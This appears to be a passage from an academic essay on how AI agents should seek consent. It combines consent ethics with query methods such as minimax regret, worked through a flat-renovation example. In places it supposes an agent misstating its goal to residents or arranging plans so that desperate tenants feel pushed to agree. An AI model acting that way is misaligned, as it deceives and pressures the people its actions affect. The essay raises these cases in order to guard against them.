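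Whether consent is valid also depends on what the agent could easily have found out. If a contractor could settle the question about the concrete with one small test hole, the agent should have the hole drilled before it asks for consent, since it can reasonably be expected to know what ten minutes' work would reveal. The people who deploy the agent can't plead ignorance on the grounds that nobody read its forecasts, because their own system produced the 40 per cent figure and they could have put it in the message.

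Some side effects will surprise everyone, so the agent should admit that there may be risks nobody has discovered, as a doctor does about an injection in one of Millum and Bromwich's examples. Dougherty argues that people can take on a risk whose nature they do not grasp, provided that they know it exists and roughly how likely and how bad it is. Ana can therefore accept a 40 per cent chance of ten more hours without following an explanation of reinforced concrete.

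### What the resident has to understand

Telling people something does not ensure that they understand it. Studies have repeatedly found that patients and research subjects misunderstand basic facts just explained to them. Millum and Bromwich begin with Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer. His oncologist talks him through the risks of an experimental vaccine, answers his questions and gives him a form, and he happily agrees. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him. He is surprised to hear of any, and says that because she is a doctor, he is sure the vaccine is safe.

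Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) implies that Miguel's consent is invalid. They hold that valid consent is an autonomous authorisation, which requires the person to understand what they are authorising, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. It does not matter where the person learned this, so a patient who is a specialist may need no explanation. The theory rests on the autonomy of the person who has the power to consent. Healey (2022) observes in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that this is the value philosophers most often give as the basis of consent.

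Millum and Bromwich think this asks far too much. On their view, the person has to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, which means sharing the asker's understanding of how her rights are about to change. Risks bear on what the asker must disclose, not on what the person must understand, so Miguel's consent is valid. They have a good argument against requiring the person to understand every fact that would affect her decision. Nobody knows all the risks of an experimental drug, so nobody could validly consent to taking one. If a defender limits the requirement to facts the doctor knows, the validity of Miguel's consent depends on the doctor's knowledge, and it is hard to see how his autonomy could explain that.

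Their minimal requirement is still stricter than it looks, because a misunderstood word can invalidate consent. In their main example, a doctor asks to insert a needle, meaning the thick needle of a biopsy gun, while the patient imagines the thin one used for drawing blood. If the patient understood "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the thick one. If he understood only the thin kind and the doctor meant only the thick kind, communication has failed and he has consented to nothing. The word "drilling" could easily cause the same problem in the flats. If the agent means a pneumatic breaker and Ana thinks it means someone putting up shelves, she has not consented to 18 hours of the breaker, however clearly the agent stated the number.

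Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer put less weight on whether such consent is valid. In an example of theirs that Millum and Bromwich discuss, someone asks to borrow a neighbour's lawn blower. The neighbour hears "lawn mower" and says yes, but she would have refused to lend the blower. Miller and Wertheimer say we can call this consent or a misunderstanding, and that the important question is whether the borrower may take the blower. They think he may, because he dealt with her fairly. They give a similar answer about patients who don't understand a proper explanation. Millum and Bromwich reply that validity still matters when the effects can be undone. If the neighbour had given the blower away by mistake, she could ask for it back. Suppose the agent learns, 12 hours into F2, that Ana misread 18 hours as 8. It may have done nothing wrong so far, but it can't keep relying on her agreement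 for the remaining 6 hours.

Dougherty takes a middle position. He agrees that people can be responsible for their own ignorance. If the person asking for consent has explained something properly and the other person chose not to read it, her consent can still be valid even though she didn't understand, which is how most of us treat terms and conditions of a reasonable length. But he thinks some facts are too important to be treated this way. He imagines a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic could move him at a 50 per cent risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could free him safely, with a 10 per cent chance that the shelter collapses first and kills him. A third option, propping up the building, would crush his foot. They have no common language, so the medic mimes moving him, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

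The medic has explained as well as he can, and nobody is at fault. Dougherty still thinks the thumbs-up isn't valid consent, because the refugee knows neither the danger nor the alternatives. He concludes that valid consent requires a person to be in a good enough position to decide, whether or not the asker could have improved that position. The person must know the major risks, the major benefits and that other options exist. Minor details fall only under the asker's duty to disclose.

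His account suits the renovation best. Ana can skip the paragraph about dust sheets at her own risk, but she can't validly waive her limit without knowing that F2 means many hours of very loud noise and that a quieter plan exists. Facilitative duties grow with what the asker can reasonably do, so an agent must do more than someone who puts a leaflet through the door. The agent can translate its message, answer questions at any hour and play Ana a recording of the breaker. It can then ask her how many hours of noise she expects, and explain again if she gets it wrong.

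### Voluntariness

Someone can fully understand a request and still have no real choice about it. Coercion is the clearest case. Most philosophers define it roughly as a threat to make a person seriously worse off than she is, or ought to be, unless she agrees. If Ana's landlord threatens to end her lease unless she accepts 18 hours, her consent isn't valid.

More often nobody makes a threat. The landlord is paying for the renovation, Ana's lease runs out in the spring, and she wonders whether refusing would hurt her chances of renewing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a practitioner asks her own patient to join her study and he fears that his care will suffer if he declines. If his fear is well founded, or if she meant him to feel it, the norm is to treat his consent as invalid. Many people think his consent is involuntary even if she did nothing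 to cause the fear, because she has power over him and he can't be certain how she will use it. Ana is in no better a position, and telling her in the message that she is free to refuse won't change that. It would help more if the landlord never saw individual answers, or if he renewed the leases first.

The agent may also work for someone other than the person Ana fears. Dougherty points out that a physician who watches a patient sign a form at gunpoint can't rely on the signature, even if the physician can't stop the gunman. The case is harder if the gunman made his threat before the patient reached the hospital, but Dougherty believes duress can invalidate consent even then. An agent that receives only a text message from Ana is always in a position much like that of the physician in the second case.

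Ana has removed her limit, so only Chloe's blocks F1, and the owner offers Chloe £20,000 to accept 14 hours of noise. Research ethics committees worry about "undue inducement", meaning an offer so attractive that it clouds a person's judgement. Philosophers who have examined the idea, including Wertheimer, tend to worry less. They disagree partly because they doubt that money stops people thinking as often as the committees fear, and partly because two complaints get confused. One is that an offer may be so good that no sensible person would refuse it. That is probably true of Chloe's offer, but it is no objection to her accepting. The other complaint, which would be a real objection, is that the money has kept her from considering the noise at all. The agent can check that by asking her what she would be agreeing to. There isn't much for her to overlook in a few hours of drilling, but the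 same sum would deserve far more suspicion if the work might damage her hearing.

Chloe can also refuse the money and be no worse off than before, so most people would call the proposal an offer and not a threat. As Dougherty explains, a popular approach counts a proposal as coercive if refusing it leaves someone below a baseline. Philosophers disagree about the baseline. Robert Nozick set it partly by what would happen if people did their duty, while David Zimmerman defined coercion without moral terms, in a way that makes some offers coercive too.

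The choice of baseline matters most for Ben, whose heating has failed. F3 would repair it before winter but give him 16 hours of noise, while the Slow plan would not reach it until March. Ben agrees to F3 because he has no decent alternative. In his 2022 paper, Singh asks, "is consent right if obtained from someone who is desperate?" and leaves the question open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the philosophical debate through the case of a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers hold that his consent is involuntary because all his options are indecent. The obvious objection is that a rich patient who must take a very unpleasant drug or die has no decent option either, and nobody thinks her doctor should withhold the drug. It apparently makes no difference that injustice caused the poor man's plight while only disease caused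 hers. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors amputated limbs to save consenting patients' lives, and they were right to do so even if builders' neglect or American policy had contributed to the injuries.

Miller and Wertheimer conclude that consent is insufficiently voluntary only if the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. Others, including Feinberg, maintain that having no good choice still makes a decision somewhat less voluntary. With a broken boiler in November, Ben can hardly choose freely if voluntariness depends on how good his options are, but he can if it depends on what the asker has done to them, because F3 gives him an option he lacked. The asker's effect on his options is the better guide to whether the agent may act on his consent, since ignoring that consent would only leave him without heat.

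But that holds only if nobody already owes Ben the repair. If the landlord has a duty to fix the heating promptly, tying the repair to F3 leaves Ben worse off than he should be if he refuses, and the offer amounts to a threat. If the agent had put the boiler last in the Slow plan to make F3 look attractive, it would have created Ben's need. In the drug trial case, the Encyclopedia suggests that the poor man would choose more freely if the investigators gave him the drug whether or not he took part. Similarly, the agent could have the boiler repaired at once and then ask Ben about F3. He may well say no, and the agent would then get a plan worth 40 instead of 60.

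### A state of mind or a message

Ana might decide that 18 hours would be fine and tell nobody. On a mental account, consent is an attitude or a decision, so she has already consented. Hurd, Larry Alexander and Peter Westen defend such accounts. On a communicative account, she hasn't consented until she expresses her decision. Dougherty and Healey have defended this view in earlier work, and Millum and Bromwich adopt it.

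Millum and Bromwich argue that consent exists to let people manage their rights and duties towards one another, which they can't do with private thoughts. They add that promising and forgiving normally require speech, and that we say somebody "gave" consent or "consented with a nod". In their most vivid example, you ask to borrow my car and offer to play my favourite card game in return, and I promise to think about it. You correctly predict that I will agree, so you take the car. I am outraged, and Millum and Bromwich claim that a mental account of consent can't explain why. This seems too quick. I hadn't made up my mind when you took the car, so a defender of the mental account can say that I had not yet consented in any sense. Ana on the bus is a better test because she has made up her mind, but people's intuitions about such cases differ. Alexander, Hurd and Westen rely on cases in which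 someone privately welcomes what she outwardly resists, and Millum and Bromwich don't share their reactions.

The dispute matters for software because, if consent is a state of mind, the agent never observes it, and Ana's reply is only evidence of it. Suppose that one in twenty residents who tap "agree" did so by accident or just to clear the screen. An agent that treats every tap as a waiver will then break a limit still in force for one in twenty of them. The seemingly hard limit then only restricts the probability of harm without consent. Singh reports Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability, which fits these cases. Acting without a person's real consent is wrong, but the actor is culpable only if they don't believe the person consented.

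If consent is a communication, Ana's tap can be the consent itself, and the agent can store it. The consent's validity still depends on Ana's state of mind, because she must understand what she is agreeing to and agree voluntarily. The main practical advantage of the communicative account is that it requires the agent to ask for consent rather than infer it. An agent with a good enough model of Ana might conclude that she is already willing and start drilling. On a mental account, it would often be right that she had consented, but on a communicative account it would have no consent until it asked her and she agreed, however accurate its model.

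An agent should require both an explicit answer and evidence of the state of mind behind it. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer propose a legal standard, "demonstrably informed consent", that would provide this evidence. It bases consent on what a person actually intends and understands, and requires whoever designs the request to produce reliable evidence of that. For the renovation, this would mean keeping Ana's own statement of what she expects alongside her yes.

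### Singh's criteria and what others have built on them

Software has mostly relied on a much weaker rule called "notice and choice", which Singh traces to work by Alan Westin in 1967. Under this rule, a company counts as respecting people's privacy if it discloses what it does with their data and asks them to agree. The rule spread because it is easy to implement. People accept whatever terms they see because the terms are complicated and they can't negotiate them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents make this worse, because one request can set off a chain of actions by several services while no human is present.

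Singh proposed nine criteria for consent between people and software agents, and sorted them using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Habermas held that anyone who communicates something implicitly claims that it is true, that they have the appropriate beliefs and intentions, and that it is justified in its social setting. These claims correspond to Singh's categories of objective, subjective and practical validity. The last column of the table below applies his criteria to the renovation.

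| Validity | Criterion | What it requires | What the agent could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | The consent is an observable communication | Ana's reply |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces her | Very little, unless she mentions a threat |
| Subjective | Truth | Her beliefs are true and complete | Her own account of the hours and the alternatives |
| Subjective | Capacity | She is mentally fit to decide | Very little from text messages |
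| Subjective | Cognition | She believes that she is consenting and intends to | Her answer to a separate, plainly worded question |
| Subjective | Attention | She is using her mental faculties | How long she spent reading, which is weak evidence |
| Practical | Statutes | She meets legal criteria such as age | Tenancy records |
| Practical | Power | The asker does not subjugate her | Who owns her flat and when her lease ends |
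| Practical | Honesty | The asker does not mislead her | Its own messages, compared with its forecasts |

The agent can check only the first criterion directly from Ana's message. It also has good evidence about honesty, though it would be judging its own honesty. The truth criterion needs a generous reading. If Ana's beliefs had to be complete, she could never consent to a plan with an uncertain forecast, and the patient in 1900 could not have consented to his enema. Elsewhere, Singh requires only that her beliefs include the relevant facts, which is more workable.

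Singh's paper set out a research programme without a working system. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) built on it. The paper represents a consent as a list of five items ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩, where G gives the consent, R receives it, N is the set of norms they agree on, g is R's stated goal and t is the action. If R asked for the consent, the norms include at least one authorisation from G and one commitment by R to bring about the goal. In F2, Ana would authorise the drilling and the agent would commit to finishing by a certain date. If the agent drilled but missed the date, it would violate the consent even if she heard no more than 18 hours of noise.

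The model follows a hybrid view in which consent has a mental and a behavioural part, and only a visible act can create or withdraw it. The researchers apply it to a real dispute about Facebook, which allegedly stored biometric data from users' photos when it suggested whom to tag. In their reconstruction, users had authorised Facebook to scan the photos for tags. That authorisation did not lift the ban on storing biometric data, so the model classes the storage as a violation.

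However, the model has a large gap for the conditions in this section. A consent becomes active as soon as the two parties agree on the norms, and the algorithms never check why they agreed, so Ana's consent would be active even if she agreed because she feared for her lease. The receiver also chooses which goal to state, and Apeiron and colleagues note that the stated goal may differ from the real one. This lets them model insincere agents, but a renovation agent built this way could tell Ana that it wants to spare her months of disruption when its objective includes only the value of the plan.

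The consent model's developers acknowledge that they have not yet put it into a real system or tested it with users. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, plans to compare the model's verdicts with people's intuitions and to extend the model to consent among more than two parties. A Utrecht master's thesis, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, ran simulations in which three types of agent, with varying sensitivity to consent, shared resources. It also examined whether large language models can reason with the consent model. For robots, *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a different list: the person, the permitted actions, the places, the period, the exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on. Lists like these record what someone agreed to, but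 not whether she understood it or felt able to refuse.

### A higher standard for an agent that gains from a yes

Nobody could meet all these conditions perfectly, and it would be absurd to try for every trivial side effect. A nurse with a queue of patients need not explain the remote risks of a clean needle to each of them, but she still may not hold anyone down. As Dougherty describes it, the standard for valid consent should be high enough to protect people but not so high that they miss out on valuable dealings with others.

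The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the need for robust consent as a matter of degree. The need grows with the risk, how much the act affects someone's life, how controversial it is, and how private a part of the body it touches. It also grows if the person asking has a conflict of interest and nobody is supervising. For F2, the risk is modest and the noise enters Ana's home but not her body, so a builder could fairly get her consent in a short conversation over the fence.

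The agent has a conflict of interest because it gains 30 points if Ana says yes and nothing if she says no, even if her refusal is well informed. It also writes the request, chooses when to send it and decides whether her reply counts as consent. So even for a few hours of drilling, it should show her both plans with the full range of hours for each, check that she has understood them, and keep her answer from the landlord. If residents could waive protection against lasting injury, the request should come from someone with nothing to gain from the answer.

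The agent should not decide for itself how much care a request needs, because it would gain by deciding that most requests need little. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has proposed an "intervention ladder" that ranks broad types of public health measure by how intrusive they are. The renovation's designers could draw up a similar ladder in advance, with the checks each step requires, without letting the agent choose where a request falls.

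An agent should make these checks before accepting a yes, but Dougherty holds that a refusal can have moral force under much weaker conditions. A person too drunk to give valid consent to anti-nausea medicine can still refuse it, and the trapped refugee's thumbs-down might have counted for something even though his thumbs-up was not enough for valid consent. If Ana says no because she has misread the dates, the agent may correct her once but should not keep explaining, and her limit stays at 10 hours unless she changes her answer.

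## How an agent chooses whose permission to ask

Preparing and answering a request that meets the conditions for valid consent takes effort, so an agent has good reason to ask only people whose answers could change its plan. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how to choose such questions when a single user answers for all the carpets, doors and boxes in a building. The method also works for a block of flats if each resident's harm limit is treated as one of these objects.

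### Free, locked and unknown features

In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The robot could instead move one of two boxes and open a door, or walk around all the boxes and open the door. The boxes might contain something fragile, and the user might want the door kept shut.

The robot knows how its actions change the world but not which changes the user will accept. It sorts the features of the world into three sets. Free features, such as its own location, may change, while locked features must not. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user tells it otherwise.

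It then plans by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a sum under linear constraints. The quantities it solves for are x(s, a), the expected number of times it will be in state s and take action a, with later visits discounted. If r(s, a) is the reward for that action, the robot maximises

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a).

One group of constraints keeps the visits consistent with the starting state and with how actions lead from state to state. Another sets x(s, a) to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, so the robot has no chance of entering such a state. Zhang and colleagues call the result a safely-optimal policy.

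### Finding the features worth asking about

A feature is worth asking about only if some set of answers would lead the robot to change it. Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown feature as "unbearably tedious" for the user.

To find these features, the robot first plans as though every unknown feature were free, and its best route crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet and plans again, and the new route moves a box and opens the door. It keeps locking combinations of the features it has found and replanning until no new ones appear. In the example, it finds the carpet, two boxes and one door. A third box and another door appear in none of these routes, so no answer about them could improve the plan.

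Four features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot doesn't have to find the best policy for each one. If the best policy under some set of locks doesn't change another feature, then locking that feature too doesn't change the best policy. This rule lets the robot skip 11 of the 16 combinations.

### Choosing the question with the smallest maximum regret

Suppose the robot already has a permitted route, however slow, and may interrupt the user once to ask whether it can change k features. It does not know how likely she is to agree to any of the changes. The robot's regret is the value it could have had by asking the best question of the same size, minus the value it gets from the question it asked. For each possible question, the robot works out which set of allowed changes would make this regret largest. It then asks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest, called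 the minimax-regret question.

The adversary gains nothing by allowing changes that the better policy doesn't make. The robot therefore only has to check the policies it found earlier that change at most k unknown features. Write W(π) for the unknown features that policy π changes, V(π) for its value, and V*(G) for the value of the best policy when only the unknown features in G are free. The maximum regret of asking about a set Q is then

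MR(Q) = max over π of [V(π) − V*(Q ∩ W(π))].

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot lost no points for crossing a carpet and up to one point for crossing any other square, so crossing carpets usually improved its score. A carpet-free route was always available. In 1,500 random layouts, their algorithm always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and it scaled much better as questions covered more features. A greedy method that builds the question step by step did nearly as well on small questions but worse on larger ones, with the widest gap when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. Choosing features at random also worked well when a question could cover almost all of them.

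These small simulations measure the regret of the question and involve no real users. At worst, a poor question leaves the robot with a slower route than it could have had. It cannot make the robot unsafe, because the robot chooses its final policy separately from the question, and that policy changes only what the user has allowed.

### The calculation for the flats

In the renovation, each resident's limit becomes an unknown feature, and a plan changes that feature if it brings the resident's total above 10 hours. The state must include each resident's hours so far, so that the planner can detect when someone reaches the limit. The planner never visits a state where it has broken a limit still in force, so it also rules out the lottery that exposes one resident to 27 hours.

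Suppose for now that a yes removes a resident's limit and a no leaves it locked at 10 hours. With nobody's limit locked, the agent would choose F1, so Ana's and Chloe's answers matter. With only Ana's locked, it would choose F3, so Ben's answer matters too. It would choose F2 with only Chloe's locked, and Slow with Ana's and Ben's locked. The other four combinations need no further planning. The agent would never need to write to a fourth resident who had less than 10 hours of noise under every plan.

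Suppose the agent may ask one resident. No single waiver permits F1, so the adversary can use only F2 or F3. F2 needs Ana's waiver and is worth 70, while F3 needs Ben's and is worth 60. Without the right waiver, the agent uses Slow, which is worth 40.

| Resident asked | Regret if F2 was possible | Regret if F3 was possible | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 − 70 = 0 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 20 |
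| Ben | 70 − 40 = 30 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 30 |
| Chloe | 70 − 40 = 30 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 30 |

If the agent asks Ana, the worst case is that she refuses when Ben would have agreed, and the agent loses 20 points. If it asks Ben, the worst case is that he refuses when Ana would have agreed, and it loses 30. It should ask Ana because the worst-case loss is smaller.

With two questions, F1 also becomes possible, and it is worth 100 if both Ana and Chloe agree.

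| Residents asked | Regret if F1 was possible | Regret if F2 was possible | Regret if F3 was possible | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Chloe | 100 − 100 = 0 | 70 − 70 = 0 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 20 |
| Ana and Ben | 100 − 70 = 30 | 70 − 70 = 0 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 30 |
| Ben and Chloe | 100 − 40 = 60 | 70 − 40 = 30 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 |

The 60 in the last row is for the case where Ana and Chloe would both have agreed but the agent never asked Ana. Chloe's yes is then useless, Ben refuses, and the agent can only choose Slow. The agent should ask Ana and Chloe.

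Maximum regret can give the same score to requests that aren't equally useful. In the first table, asking Ben and asking Chloe both score 30, the same as asking nobody. But Ben's consent would raise the value from 40 to 60, while Chloe's would add nothing unless Ana also consented. An agent that had to choose between Ben and Chloe should ask Ben.

The restriction to one interruption also makes less sense here. It suits a single user who would rather deal with everything at once, but Ana isn't interrupted again when the agent writes to Chloe the next day. The agent could ask Ana first, then ask Chloe if Ana agrees and Ben if she refuses. It would still send only two requests, and it would always end up with the best plan the residents would allow:

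- 100 if Ana and Chloe agree
- 70 if Ana agrees and Chloe refuses
- 60 if Ana refuses and Ben agrees
- 40 if Ana and Ben both refuse

Its maximum regret is therefore zero, compared with 20 for the best fixed pair. Zhang and colleagues recognise the advantage of asking in stages, since the robot needs to know about the boxes only if it may open the door, but they focus on the single question. Asking in stages takes longer. If Chloe knows how the agent works, she can also infer from being asked that Ana has agreed and that F1 now depends only on her own answer.

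### If the agent can guess the answers

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for language-model agents that, unlike minimax regret, uses probabilities. The agent estimates how much each possible answer to a question would improve its decision, weights the improvements by how likely the answers are, and subtracts the burden of replying on the user. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no question has a net value above zero. In simulated guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

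Suppose Ana has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing and Ben has an 80 per cent chance. The expected gain is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points from asking Ana and 0.8 × 20 = 16 points from asking Ben. If both requests are equally burdensome, the agent asks Ben under Dong and colleagues' rule, but it would ask Ana under minimax regret regardless of these probabilities.

Expected gain is the better guide for booking a flight. When an agent is choosing whose consent to seek, however, expected gain favours people who are likely to say yes, including those who find it hard to say no. If Ben agrees to everything because he is behind with his rent, an agent following this rule is more likely to ask him. That is a good reason to prefer minimax regret here, even though the agent will sometimes ask someone who was always going to refuse.

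### When every plan needs a waiver

So far the agent could always fall back on Slow. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without any permitted way to do its task. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or can prove that none exists. To ask as few questions as possible on average, it does need an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free.

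In one example, an agent can take either of two routes. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 50 per cent chance of being free to change, and features 2 and 3 have a 60 per cent chance each. An obvious method is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it most likely to be free. This method starts with feature 2 or 3 and takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 takes only 1.7, because both routes change it and a no rules out both.

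Zhang and colleagues turn the search into two set-cover problems, which require picking items so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. To prove that no safe policy exists, the robot must find locked features such that every candidate policy changes at least one of them. To prove that one does exist, it must find at least one free feature in each "irreducible infeasible set", a group of features that blocks every policy if all of them are locked but not if any one is free. In the example, these sets are feature 1 alone and features 2 and 3 together.

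The robot can't tell in advance which of the two problems it will be able to solve, so it has to make progress on both. Under one of Zhang and colleagues' heuristics, it asks about the feature with the largest expected progress on the two combined. Under a second, it also estimates how many questions will remain after each answer. Suppose feature 1 is 90 per cent likely to be free and the others only 10 per cent. Under the first heuristic, the robot still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. Under the second, it starts with feature 2 and needs 2.09, because there is probably no safe route and starting with feature 2 is the quicker way to prove it.

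The experiments used 200 random trials at each setting, in grids with 10, 12 or 14 carpets. Both heuristics came close to the smallest possible number of questions. They were also far faster than computing the optimal question, which took about 41 seconds each time with 14 carpets.

Suppose the renovation agent learns that Slow would break the fire regulations. Consent from either Ana or Ben is then enough to permit a plan, and if both refuse, the agent has proved that it cannot do the job within the limits. It never has to ask Chloe. If Ana is 50 per cent likely to agree and Ben 60 per cent, starting with Ben takes 1.4 questions on average, compared with 1.5 for starting with Ana. The agent would therefore ask Ben first, even though Ana's waiver permits a more valuable plan. If he agrees, it can use the 2018 method to decide whether to ask anyone else.

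If both refuse, the agent stops and tells the user. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this a weakness, because in many settings people expect an agent to finish its task and minimize unavoidable side effects. That seems right for damage to the user's own rug but wrong for Ana's and Ben's limits, which the user has no right to waive. The job can wait until somebody finds a quieter method. Their other objection, that the robot has to know beforehand which side effects are possible, does apply to the flats, because the agent cannot ask about noise it has not foreseen.

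### Learning side effects from people's reactions

Other researchers have dropped that assumption and let the agent learn about side effects from feedback. In Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, a robot chooses where to ask for help and what kind to request. A person might approve an action, correct it, rank two actions or demonstrate a better one. Each kind of feedback requires some effort, and the person provides it with some probability. The robot looks for situations where its predictions have been most wrong and asks for feedback that should teach it a lot for the effort.

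In their simulations, this led to penalties for side effects that were similar to or smaller than those from the alternatives. Corrections taught the robot quickly but required constant supervision, while simple approvals needed many more examples. Avoiding side effects also made the tasks longer. In a navigation task where some damage to the grass was unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal was about 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 49 for one that tried to avoid them. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), the journal version, adds a pilot study with 12 people and a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm to move objects without hitting others. The paper reports that the method also sped up learning with a physical robot.

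This approach is less suitable for waivers. The robot learns a penalty and weighs it against its task, the trade-off that harm limits are meant to prevent. It also uses feedback about some situations to predict harm in others. That is sensible for vases, but Ana's tolerance of drilling does not give the agent permission to drill next to Chloe. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), general feedback can change an agent's beliefs about a user without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

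A question can also change what people pay attention to. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 participants gave demonstrations to a robot. When the robot first explained which feature it did not understand, participants became less consistent about the other features. In one task, their treatment of a laptop varied more than three times as much as it did without the explanation. Similarly, a request that focuses on total hours might distract Ana from the Saturday mornings when she teaches. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) found that asking questions before acting prevented large early mistakes, but an agent that relied only on those questions struggled when the user's preferences changed.

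*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured the burden that an agent's questions place on a user's attention. It limited eight language models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking. The limits reduced the burden by 36 to 73 per cent, and the models kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. Simulated users answered the questions, but human annotators helped check the burden measure.

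Once a model in the study had used up its budget of questions, it carried on without asking. That is acceptable when the missing answer is the user's favourite colour, but an agent that has run out of questions for Ana must keep to her limit. The study's budgets did not count confirmations that the customer-service rules made mandatory. An agent's budget should not count requests for waivers either, because running out of questions should never allow it to exceed a limit without a waiver.

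### Differences between residents and carpets

In Zhang and colleagues' papers, one user answers all the agent's questions, and she is also the person who wants the switch turned off. The 2020 paper leaves the case of one robot with several users to future work. In the flats example, the regret of 30 that the agent calculates for not asking Ana probably reflects the owner's loss more than Ana's.

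The basic method also allows only two answers, free or locked, but a resident may accept extra noise up to a limit. If the agent asks Ana only about the 25 hours of F1 and she refuses, it will fall back on Slow and lose 30 points, without learning that she would have accepted the 18 hours of F2. The 2018 paper discusses a similar complication with doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them again, which increases the number of possible questions. In Ana's case, it is simpler for the agent to describe the plans and ask for the highest number of hours she would accept.

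An agent that could ask Ana only yes-or-no questions about hours might take a long time to narrow down her answer, and she will mind a long series of questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that an established minimax-regret method can bound the regret after the questions are asked, but cannot determine in advance how many questions it will take to reach a given bound.

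Both papers also assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about another. But neighbours talk, so Chloe may refuse because Ana did. The 2018 paper suggests that if the robot knows all the boxes are alike, it needs to ask about only one. With residents, an agent may use Ana's answer to predict Chloe's and decide whether to write to her, but it needs Chloe's own consent before it exceeds her limit.

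Chloe may also not reply, in which case her limit stays the same. The user in these papers has settled views that the robot can't influence, but the renovation agent may be able to sway the answers it receives. That problem needs a different kind of solution.

### Whether the burden of being asked is fair

Ana's waiver is usually worth the most to the agent, so it usually asks her first. An earlier study of regret-based questions, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), found that its method generated no questions about most combinations of state and action, and up to eight about a few "high impact" ones. This is efficient when one person answers every question. If each combination belonged to a different resident, most residents would get no requests and a few would get as many as eight.

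A request takes up a person's time, and refusing can be awkward. If Ana refuses, the project loses between 10 and 60 points, depending on what Ben and Chloe would accept, so she is likely to face more pressure to agree than they are. The people whose waivers are worth most often live closest to the work and already put up with the most noise.

But being asked can also be an advantage. In the version of F3 that repairs Ben's heating before winter, he might happily accept 16 hours of noise. An agent that can ask only one question asks Ana, and if she refuses, Ben waits until March without having had the choice. Someone who isn't asked also has no chance to request compensation. Spreading the requests equally would not help much, since asking Chloe before Ana could easily bother her for nothing.

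The agent can therefore reasonably ask some residents more often than others, but it should not choose them only by how much their waivers would help the project. With the earlier penalty of 3 points per hour of noise, only F2 scores better than Slow, and only by 3 points. The agent has no reason to ask Ben or Chloe, and it should not ask Ana either if answering would be more trouble to her than 3 points are worth.

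The designers should also limit how often the agent may ask each person, since a limit on the total number of requests would let it send all of them to Ana. They could post the plans where every resident can see them, so that Ben can volunteer for F3 without waiting to be asked. Residents who don't want any requests should be able to say so once and keep their 10-hour limits.

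## Keeping an agent within what was agreed

Suppose Ana has agreed to 18 hours of noise and the agent has started on F2. The work takes several weeks, and before each step the agent has to check that her agreement covers that step.

### What a yes covers

People consent to an act under a particular description, which can include its purpose. To adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who lets a physician touch his testicles during a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. The scope of a consent is the acts, amounts, causes and period that it covers. Ana's consent covers up to 18 hours in total of drilling and breaking concrete for F2. The noise must come from the planned work and occur in March or April, but never on a Saturday morning.

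Her original limit allows 10 hours without asking, so the agent needs her consent only for the hours after that. Each of those hours has to fall within every part of the scope. If the work slips into June, the agent has to ask her again, even if she has heard only 12 hours by then.

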